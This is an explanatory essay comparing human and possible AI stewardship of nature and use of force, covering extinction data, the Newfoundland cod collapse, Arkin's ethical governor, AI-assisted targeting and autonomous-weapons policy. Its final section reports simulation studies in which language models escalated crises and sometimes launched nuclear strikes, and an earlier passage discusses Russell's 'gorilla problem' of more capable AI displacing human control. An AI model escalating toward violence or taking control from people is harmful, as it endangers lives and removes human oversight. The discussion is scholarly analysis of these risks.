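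Many scientists think extinctions are now accelerating towards a sixth mass extinction, comparable to the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Kristen Saban and John Wiens dispute this. According to *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), they studied 912 species of plants and animals that died out in the past 500 years and found that extinctions among land vertebrates, plants and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) peaked about a century ago and have since declined. In a companion paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025), Wiens and Saban counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) lost since 1500. That is 0.45% of the genera that conservation scientists have assessed, and 76% of the lost genera lived only on islands.

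These counts could miss many extinctions. Assessors have looked at only 3% of arthropod genera. A recent extinction can also take decades to confirm, which would make the latest rates look too low. Wiens and Saban checked for this by adding 37 genera listed as possibly extinct, and the peak stayed around 1900.

An extinction rate can fall and still be very high. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. At the natural background rate it uses, about seven of the 29,400 species in its study would have been lost by 2020. The estimate of 543 may be too high, since the list that Wiens and Saban used has only 989 extinct species of all kinds since 1500. But even a third of 543 would be about 25 times the number expected at the background rate.

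Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who argued in 2023 that a mass extinction had begun, told Science News (*A sixth mass extinction?*) that counting extinct species misses population collapses among surviving ones. An insect species reduced to one small population, for example, no longer pollinates much even though it is not extinct. Wiens himself thinks climate change could destroy 30% or 40% of all species within a century. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call the situation a mass extinction. Hatfield and colleagues conclude that human-era losses fall far short of those of 66 million years ago, when about 76% of species died, but have probably exceeded those of almost every extinction episode since.

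### An unusual predator

People tend to kill healthy adult animals, which are the ones that breed, while most other predators take the young, the old and the sick. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that hunters, fishers or wild predators kill in a year, and found that fishers kill adult prey at up to 14 times the typical rate of other predators. The University of Victoria's *Are humans unsustainable super predators?* reports that people kill large land carnivores, such as wolves and bears, at nine times the rate at which those animals kill each other.

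Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators* raises a serious objection to the fishing figure. It used 223 fish stocks from the same database to compare fishing with all natural deaths, most of which are due to predators. On average, fishing killed about half as many adults as natural causes did. Both results can be true. Fishing takes about 14% of the weight of adult fish each year, compared with about 1% for a typical marine predator, according to *Seeing humans as superpredators* in Science News. If two dozen kinds of predator each take 1%, people take far more than any other single species but less than the others combined. The total matters more than the ranking for judging whether a stock will last, and a 14% catch could be sustainable in a fast-growing stock.

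### What people have managed to keep

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which villagers had shared a resource for centuries without ruining it. In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay grew on private land, so each family's hay supply limited how many cows it could send, and any neighbour could check by counting them. The official who fined offenders kept half the money.

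Ostrom found similar features in Spanish irrigation districts and Japanese village forests. It was clear who could use the resource, users helped write the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. She also described failures, including Turkish fisheries where no such rules took hold. Because she chose many of her cases for having lasted, they can't be used to estimate how often commons survive. But they show that people can share a resource without destroying it, even when no owner or government steps in.

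In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021), Erle Ellis and colleagues use a reconstruction of past populations and land use to estimate that people already lived on nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago. In areas that now look wild, the number of vertebrate species today correlates more closely with past land use than with present land use. That suggests people often lived in rich landscapes without wiping out most of the wildlife, though they may simply have settled where wildlife was already richest. Some of these landscapes had also lost their largest animals before the reconstruction starts, as Australia had long before.

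The best example on a global scale is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic. The problem was easier to solve than most, since a few companies made the gases and could sell substitutes.

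Penny Langhammer and colleagues reviewed 186 studies, covering 665 trials, to test whether conservation works in general (*The positive impact of conservation action*, 2024). Each trial compared a place or population that received help with a similar one that did not. In about two-thirds of the trials, the help either improved matters or slowed the decline. Slowing a decline is a modest success, and researchers may be more likely to study well-run projects. Still, the comparison with doing nothing is the right one, and few other claims about stewardship have evidence as good. Large animals have come back in Europe as people have become more willing to live near them. Svenning and colleagues report that wolf numbers there have risen by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, from a very low base.

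### What other species do with an opening

Bacteria caused the largest known change that living things have made to the planet. Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air. Animals, including people, exist only because of that oxygen, but it was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have helped to bring on a long ice age by removing methane, which had kept the planet warm. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, because they left so few fossils.

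Reindeer provide a better-documented case. In 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 of them on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, as an emergency food supply for its men. The island had thick beds of lichen and no wolves. The biologist David Klein tells what followed in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968):

| Year | Reindeer |
|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 |
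| 1957 | 1,350 |
| 1963 | 6,000 |
| 1966 | 42 |

The herd grew by about a third a year at first and still by more than a quarter a year up to 1963. Lichen grows back very slowly, so the animals were eating a stock that had taken decades to build up. By 1963 they weighed far less than in 1957. Nearly all of them starved the next winter, which was exceptionally snowy. Of the 42 that Klein found in 1966, 41 were female and the one male was probably infertile, so the herd was going to die out.

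These reindeer behaved as reindeer do everywhere, but on the mainland, wolves, disease and hard winters keep herds down. What looks like balance in nature is usually the result of such checks. Introduced predators follow the same pattern. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that introduced species have contributed to a third of documented animal extinctions. Humans are partly to blame because they carried most of those species across the sea, but the snake destroyed the bird populations without having any human failings.

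Other species are not better stewards of natural resources than humans are. People have done more damage than any other animal because they can reach everywhere and little limits them. They are also the only species known to have noticed that they were overusing a resource and written a rule about it.

### Killing one's own kind

The best comparison for violence is *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), by José María Gómez and colleagues, who compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. On average, about 0.3% of deaths were caused by members of the same species, including the killing of infants. Closely related species tend to have similar rates, so the researchers could use the mammal family tree to predict a human rate of about 2%. Primates in general are relatively violent. Meerkats have a much higher rate, at nearly one death in five.

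They then compared the prediction with records and skeletons from about 600 human populations. Killing by other people caused close to 2% of deaths in prehistoric bands and tribes, a far higher share in some later societies, and a much lower one in many modern states. Homicide and war together now cause roughly 1% of deaths worldwide. The prehistoric figures are uncertain because few skeletons survive and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Like the outlawing of slavery, the later changes happened too fast for evolution to have caused them, which is further evidence against Dietrich.

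A low average rate of killing is only partial evidence that people make good decisions about the use of force, though. Unlike a meerkat, a government can start a war that kills a million members of its own species. It can also go eighty years without using a nuclear weapon and then start a nuclear war in an afternoon.

### The collapse of the Newfoundland cod

Most human failures of stewardship combine several faults, and the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador had all four described earlier. For centuries, boats seldom landed more than 300,000 tonnes a year. Factory trawlers began arriving from Europe in the 1950s, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, excluded most foreign ships and then built up its own fleet.

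The government aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Later reconstructions suggest that the boats took at least twice that, because there were far fewer cod than the scientists believed. The scientists had relied heavily on how much the trawlers caught per hour, which is a poor guide to how many fish are left when the fish gather in dense shoals. If a skipper with sonar can find one good shoal a day, his daily catch will be much the same whether a hundred shoals are left or ten. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the cod to come to them, complained through the 1980s that fewer and smaller fish were arriving.

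By 1989, the scientists had recognised their mistake and advised that the government's own policy implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000 because cutting it to 125,000 would have closed fish plants in towns with no other employer. In July 1992 the government shut the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The fishery stayed closed to full commercial fishing until 2024, when it reopened with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

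Scientists still argue over how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers blamed overfishing in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?* (1994). Cold water may have sped up the collapse, but a larger stock would have had a better chance of surviving the cold.

| Fault | What went wrong | Could better AI have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
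| Knowledge | Few surveys, and unreported discards of small fish | In part. It could get more from sonar and catch records, but somebody still has to send out survey ships |
| Calculation | Trust in trawler catch rates that stayed high as the stock fell | Largely. The conflict with inshore catches was there to find |
| Coordination | Foreign fleets before 1977, and afterwards just outside the limit | In part. It could track ships and draft agreements, but governments would have to enforce them |
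| Aims | This year's jobs put ahead of the stock | Not as an adviser |

Better analysis would have helped most in the early 1980s, when a modest cut might have been enough. By 1989 the minister had good advice and rejected it. An AI with the final say could have imposed the lower quota, but only if its designers had told it to put the stock first. If they had told it to protect employment until the next election, it might have chosen 235,000 tonnes, as the minister did.

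### Two opposite lessons

Even if this record shows that humans are poor stewards, concluding that AI would do better requires two further assumptions. The first is that the causes of human failure will be absent in AI. This is plausible for errors such as miscounting cod, and for hunters' inability to see declines that lasted longer than their own lives. It is much less plausible for rivalry between owners, which their AI systems could continue. The second is that AI's goals will include the survival of the living world, which evidence of human failure cannot establish.

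The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people allow it. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are, and calls this the gorilla problem. The giant animals also met a more capable newcomer, and most did not survive.

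This inference also rests on the assumptions that greater capability will give AI power over people, that AI's aims will conflict with ours or take no account of us, and that we won't be able to restrain it. Human intelligence probably gave people their power over gorillas, but a newcomer can displace other species without it, as the snake on Guam did. People easily came into conflict over land and food because they, like all animals, evolved to survive and reproduce. AI need not have those drives, but it might still compete with us for energy and land if they were useful for its aims.

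Our position differs greatly from the gorillas' because people are designing AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. Russell himself relies on this difference, since his solution is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them. But designing AI helps us only to the extent that designers can give it the aims they intend.

The two lessons can even both be right. An AI could restore the cod and also leave people with no say over the sea.

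The animal record gives little statistical support to either lesson. We can use a sample to predict a new case when the case comes from the same population, as when we use data from some islands to predict what will happen on another. All the species here, including our own, are products of natural selection, and Sandom and colleagues' 64% figure concerns where one primate species spread. An AI system gets its aims from training, its owners can copy or alter it overnight, and two equally capable systems could have quite different aims. Language models may pick up human habits from their training text, but we would have to test the models to find out how much.

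Mountain gorillas could be evidence for either side. Their population fell to a few hundred in the 1980s. By 2018 it had recovered to more than 1,000, because people paid for rangers and vets and kept farmers out of the parks. People proved able to care for the gorillas, which had no way to make them do so.

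## Would machines use force more justly than soldiers and commanders?

Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and honest mistake, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could kill fewer. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he accepts that robots would sometimes break the laws of war, but claims they could do so less often than soldiers, saving enough lives to make the research worthwhile. He writes about conduct in war and says almost nothing about when to resort to force.

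### What a robot could do that a soldier can't

A robot doesn't have to protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. A soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a man taking his wife to hospital, and if he waits to find out, he may die. A robot could let the car come close enough to see who is inside, and at worst the army would lose a machine. This is probably Arkin's best reason, though it is weaker when the robot is guarding people. If thirty soldiers are asleep behind the checkpoint, waiting puts them at risk whether a robot or a soldier is on duty.

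Arkin adds that designers can build robots without anger, panic or the wish for revenge. Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than any officer. A robot attached to a squad could record and report crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

He also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", fitting new information to existing beliefs. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had convinced themselves that a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's radar system showed the aircraft climbing.

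Emotion can also stop people from killing, though. Arkin cites the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15% of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions. Historians now doubt that Marshall had the data to support this, but if he was roughly right, ordinary reluctance to kill saved many lives. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and fleeing villagers and told his gunners to fire on the Americans if they attacked. A robot that simply followed orders wouldn't have done that, but Arkin proposes building robots that can refuse orders.

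### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students designed a program that they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the robot's weapons, and it checks every proposal to fire:

1. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
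2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply on every mission. Others come from the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell troops when they may fire. If even one prohibition applies, the robot holds its fire.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to destroy enemy convoys. Without one the robot also holds its fire, so it never shoots merely because shooting is allowed.
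4. If there is such an order, the governor estimates the deaths and damage from different weapons and release points. It compares the estimates with a limit that depends on the target's importance.
5. The robot fires only if some combination stays within the limit. Otherwise, it reports why it refused, so that it or its commander can make a new plan.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the advisor would show the operator why the robot had refused, require two people to overrule the refusal, and send a record to military lawyers.

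The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack.

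This second result depended heavily on the designers' choices. The governor tries the most effective weapon first and turns to a weaker one only if the expected harm exceeds the limit. In the group's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile had a 20% chance and could kill civilians up to 20 feet away. A governor designed to prioritize the taxi's passengers would have tried the missile first. The limits, also invented, allowed no civilian harm for the least important targets and high civilian harm for the most important. The people who set those limits make most of the judgment that proportionality requires.

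The designers also assumed that the drone could accurately identify what was in view, which is often the hardest part. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (about 2013), Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they met international standards. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), he described the governor as a prototype and said that battlefield use of this kind of technology was "likely a decade or two away". The US Army had paid $300,000 for the original project, and Arkin told Communications of the ACM that developers get little or no feedback about whether the military will use their work. There seems to be no public record of the governor being used on a real weapon.

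### How badly do soldiers behave?

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that a team of US Army experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

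The troops' opinions were worse than their reported conduct. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of all the troops surveyed thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Arkin also reports that 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

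These figures are limited evidence about unlawful killing, because they record what troops were willing to admit and the misconduct they measure is mostly broken property and kicks. Published accounts of the survey also differ. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%. Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, said that the troops had not acted on their angry thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating civilians.

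Warner and colleagues also studied training, a much cheaper remedy than robots. Officers and sergeants in an infantry brigade in Iraq discussed clips from war films with their own soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed admitted damaging property needlessly, and about three months afterwards 5.0% did. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%.

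The training may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just taken the course knew which answers their officers wanted. Violence in Iraq also fell sharply over those months, and heavy combat was the best predictor of misconduct. Still, if an hour or so of discussion can produce even part of the improvement, the fair comparison for a robot is a trained soldier in a well-led unit rather than the average soldier of 2006.

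### The Kabul strike

Many civilians die because someone misidentified them. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport, an American drone killed an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi and nine of his relatives. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists seven children among the dead, the youngest two years old.

Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a team in Qatar wrongly identified Ahmadi as a threat and followed his car around the city. The surveillance lasted eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). During that time, he stopped at a place that analysts linked to the Islamic State and exchanged a computer bag with someone. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so the analysts took the exchange as a sign of another attack (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

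Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The team had a legitimate aim, protecting the evacuation. The team lacked sources on the ground, but Said thought the main failure was in how people put the intelligence together. So of the four possible faults in a decision, the main ones here were calculation and coordination.

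A machine might well have done the calculation better. Suppose that 5,000 white Corollas like Ahmadi's were on the roads that day and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that a bomber was 50 times as likely as another driver to stop at the suspect address, and five times as likely to exchange a bag there. If a driver did both, the odds that he was the bomber would rise 250-fold, from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 20. He would still almost certainly be innocent, although anyone who had watched him all day for signs of guilt might feel sure he was the bomber.

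However, the machine would need good estimates of how strongly each clue pointed to a bomb. If frightened analysts told it that a bomber was 5,000 times more likely than someone without a bomb to make that stop, it would repeat their mistake and put the chance of a bomb above 80%.

Time was also short. Said told reporters that he had weeks to study the data while the team had only hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that a review of the video found evidence of a child at the site two minutes before the launch. Software built only to spot children might have caught it.

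Said warned against generalising from one hurried strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises doubts about the drone programme's basic methods. The best test of whether AI would have helped would be to show software and fresh analysts the same video, mixed with video of real attackers, but the full investigation is classified.

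### Can a machine understand what it sees?

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued against Arkin that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, because the difference often depends on what people are doing and why. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a mine or opening an irrigation ditch. Sharkey also pointed out that nobody has a measure of proportionality that a programmer could code.

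Arkin concedes much of this. He wants to begin with narrow tasks in wars between states, where uniforms and tanks make recognition easier, and he doesn't propose such robots for fighting insurgents. In the UNODA chapter he also acknowledges that ethical and legal rules are abstract, that their terms change meaning with the context, and that they can conflict.

Part of Sharkey's objection has weakened since 2010. Current AI models can describe a night-time scene and suggest several reasons why a man might be digging. But an attacker needs to know which explanation is right, and an enemy will try to make the wrong one look convincing. Automation has also introduced errors. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen.

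The objection about proportionality applies to human commanders too. A machine could at least apply the same standard every time. That would be an improvement if the standard were good, but if it were too permissive, every machine in the army would apply it.

### Who would be responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon that learns for itself commits a war crime, its programmers and the commander who sent it could all say that they had not foreseen what it would do, and it would make no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

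Arkin answers that a human must always bear responsibility, and his advisor program would record who had approved what. The law can also hold a commander responsible for taking a risk, even if she couldn't predict the exact result. If she releases a weapon near a town knowing that it sometimes attacks buses, she is at fault if it attacks one. This reply is more convincing for known risks than for a weapon that passes every test and then does something nobody imagined.

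Human control does not guarantee that anyone is held to account, either. People made every decision in Kabul, and Said did not recommend criminal discipline for any of them. Analysts, commanders and a drone crew shared responsibility, and each had only part of the information. Adding an AI system and its manufacturer would probably make responsibility even harder to assign, unless the law specified in advance who was responsible for the system's mistakes.

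### Is it worse to die by a machine's decision?

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the lawyer Christof Heyns argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they cannot understand what it means to end a life. In his view, letting a machine make that decision treats the victim as an object and leaves that person no chance to appeal to the killer's humanity.

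Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that most killing in war is already impersonal. A gunner who shells a map reference ten miles away doesn't think about the individuals there, and they can't appeal to him. Defenders also argue that there is little dignity in being killed by an enraged soldier. Sparrow reviews this debate in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and concludes that the case for considering such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

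How much weight to give dignity is a moral question that better sensors won't settle. Someone who thinks it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill could accept that robots would kill fewer civilians and still oppose using them. But that person would have to defend the additional deaths caused by using soldiers instead, and the civilians at risk might care more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

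### Would cheaper force mean more wars?

A leader who can send machines instead of soldiers risks fewer of their own side's lives and may be more willing to go to war. Arkin lists this among the objections to his proposal. The objection is important because his argument concerns how robots would behave in a given war, and total harm also depends on how many wars there are. If robots cut civilian deaths per war by 40%, a two-thirds increase in the number of similar wars would cancel the gain.

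Body armour and bombers also protect soldiers, and few people would give them up to make war less tempting. Force that puts few soldiers at risk can also do good, such as stopping a massacre when voters would not accept casualties. The American drone campaign in Pakistan is evidence for both sides. The United States carried out hundreds of strikes in a country it was not prepared to invade, so drones probably led to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. But some strikes may have replaced larger and bloodier operations. Nobody has good evidence on how much autonomous weapons would change the number of wars.

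### Could events move too fast to stop?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, worries about how such weapons would interact. In *Army of None* (2018), he compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile armies have no outside authority to pause the fighting. Machines that responded to one another's moves could therefore turn a collision between drones into a battle before either government knew about it.

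Hill and Gerras (2024), who both teach at the US Army War College, also start from the speed of combat in *Beyond Belief* but recommend nearly the opposite. They think future battles will overwhelm any human who has to approve each step, and they quote Frank Kendall, then head of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect Russia and China to build AI that makes lethal decisions independently, and they want the United States to build it too, test it against human experts and negotiate arms control from a position of strength.

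Kendall may be right about who would win, but that doesn't show that the faster side would fight more justly. Governments face a coordination problem, because each could have good reasons to remove people from its own decisions even if both became less safe. Some delegation is already routine. Arkin reports in a UNODA chapter that at least 30 countries have or are developing weapons, such as ship defences, that can fire under human supervision without a person approving each shot. A gun that shoots at missiles about to hit its own ship poses little risk of starting a war, but the risk would be much greater with software that could order a strike on the base that launched them.

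### Could AI advice make leaders less wise about war?

The decision to go to war raises different problems, because an AI system is more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. Under just-war theory, the tradition concerned with when war is morally permissible, leaders should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success and should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Applying either principle requires prediction, a task that seems suited to AI.

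Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that machines are less suited to decisions about force than they look. He admits that the human record is dismal. Leaders have started hopeless wars out of revenge, fear and overconfidence, and in 2022 many experts wrongly expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. AI might correct some of these errors, but it learns from past cases, and success means something different in each war. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Someone has to choose among these goals before anyone can estimate the odds of success.

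Renic worries more that leaders who receive a forecast as a percentage will stop asking what the war is for. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and overlooked how long their opponents were willing to fight. A good AI system would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya would bring a quick military victory, but the country collapsed afterwards. Renic also warns of action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which makes goalkeepers dive at penalties when they would sometimes do better to stay still. He thinks a system that keeps presenting options for attack could strengthen this bias.

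These dangers are plausible, but people made the mistakes in Vietnam and Libya without AI. The cases show that leaders can let a narrow measure replace judgment, but not that AI would make this more common. AI advice about what would happen to Libya five years after the victory might have helped. Researchers could test Renic's claim by giving experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice and comparing the questions they ask.

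Renic proposes keeping decision-making slow enough for people to weigh political, legal and moral questions before they act. A government under attack may not be able to wait, but one considering whether to start a war usually can.

### What is known from current wars?

The best-known case of AI-assisted targeting is Lavender, an Israeli system. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender had been right about 90% of the time in an early check. Renic quotes the magazine's claim that people often spent only 20 seconds on a target before authorising the bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

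If the reported figures are correct, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts examined each target independently. Outside investigators have not had enough access to settle the dispute.

In the magazine's account, commanders share the blame with the software. In the first weeks of the war, they reportedly allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have lowered that limit, because people set it. But the system reportedly supplied targets fast enough for the limit to apply thousands of times.

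In Ukraine, both sides use drones whose software can follow a target on the final approach after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures measure how often drones hit the targets people had chosen, not whether those people chose well.

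No published study appears to compare civilian harm from similar military operations with and without AI, so there is no direct evidence from war for or against Arkin's prediction. Such a study would be hard to do, because armies keep their strike records secret and AI changes which targets they attack, and how many. Counting deaths per strike would not be enough. If AI reduced civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but allowed an army to carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

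### The rules so far

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing laws of war apply to them. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 agreement that restricts certain conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a result. The current group must draft elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a conference in November 2026. A common proposal is to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, or that select people as targets, and to regulate the rest.

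Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions don't bind states. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks and three voted against. In November 2025, one of the Assembly's committees backed another resolution by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among the five.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on them, revised in January 2023, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon had passed its tests and reviews, a commander could satisfy the directive by judging where, when and against what to release it, even if the weapon then chose its own targets.

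## What do AI models choose in simulated wars and nuclear crises?

No government is known to let an AI system decide whether to go to war, so researchers have no record of such decisions to examine. Instead, they have asked language models to play or advise national leaders in invented crises. Some models have readily used nuclear weapons in these simulations. How alarming that is depends partly on what people do in similar positions.

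### The human record

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. Nobody has used one in war in the 81 years since, although leaders came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

In another near miss, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received the warnings, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had registered as rocket exhaust.

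People who want humans to keep control of nuclear weapons often cite Petrov, who had the common sense that the warning system lacked. The incident is good evidence against launching automatically when one sensor gives a warning, but much weaker evidence about how people compare with advanced AI. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and a different officer might have reported the warning as real. A current language model might also have noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

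Wargames offer more cases because they put people in a crisis without the danger. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. But another game, a 1983 American exercise called Proud Prophet, ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken.

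The journalist Fred Kaplan describes how two groups of Obama administration officials played the same war game, in which Russia fired a nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputies responded with conventional force, while their bosses, the cabinet secretaries, chose a nuclear strike on Belarus.

The public may be less restrained than the officials in Pauly's games. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Most approved of instead launching a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

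The real record is too short to show whether human leaders are very careful with nuclear weapons or have been fairly lucky. If the chance of nuclear use were 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without it. At 3.6% a year, that chance would still have been about 5%. Counting crises instead of years gives a similar result. If leaders had faced ten crises as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, each with a 26% chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still have been a 5% chance that all ten ended without it.

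It can rule out extreme recklessness, though. If leaders used nuclear weapons in nine out of ten such crises, ten peaceful endings in a row would be practically impossible.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the first large tests. In each simulation, one language model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

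*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the results. All five models escalated early, and none had de-escalated by the end. Escalation was sudden and followed no predictable pattern. The simulated countries built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. This suggests that such training can reduce escalation, although one model is weak evidence. The others included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, which their makers replaced long ago, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

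Unlike most research in this area, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. It used a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, played by 214 national-security experts in teams (107 experts in an early version of the paper). The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

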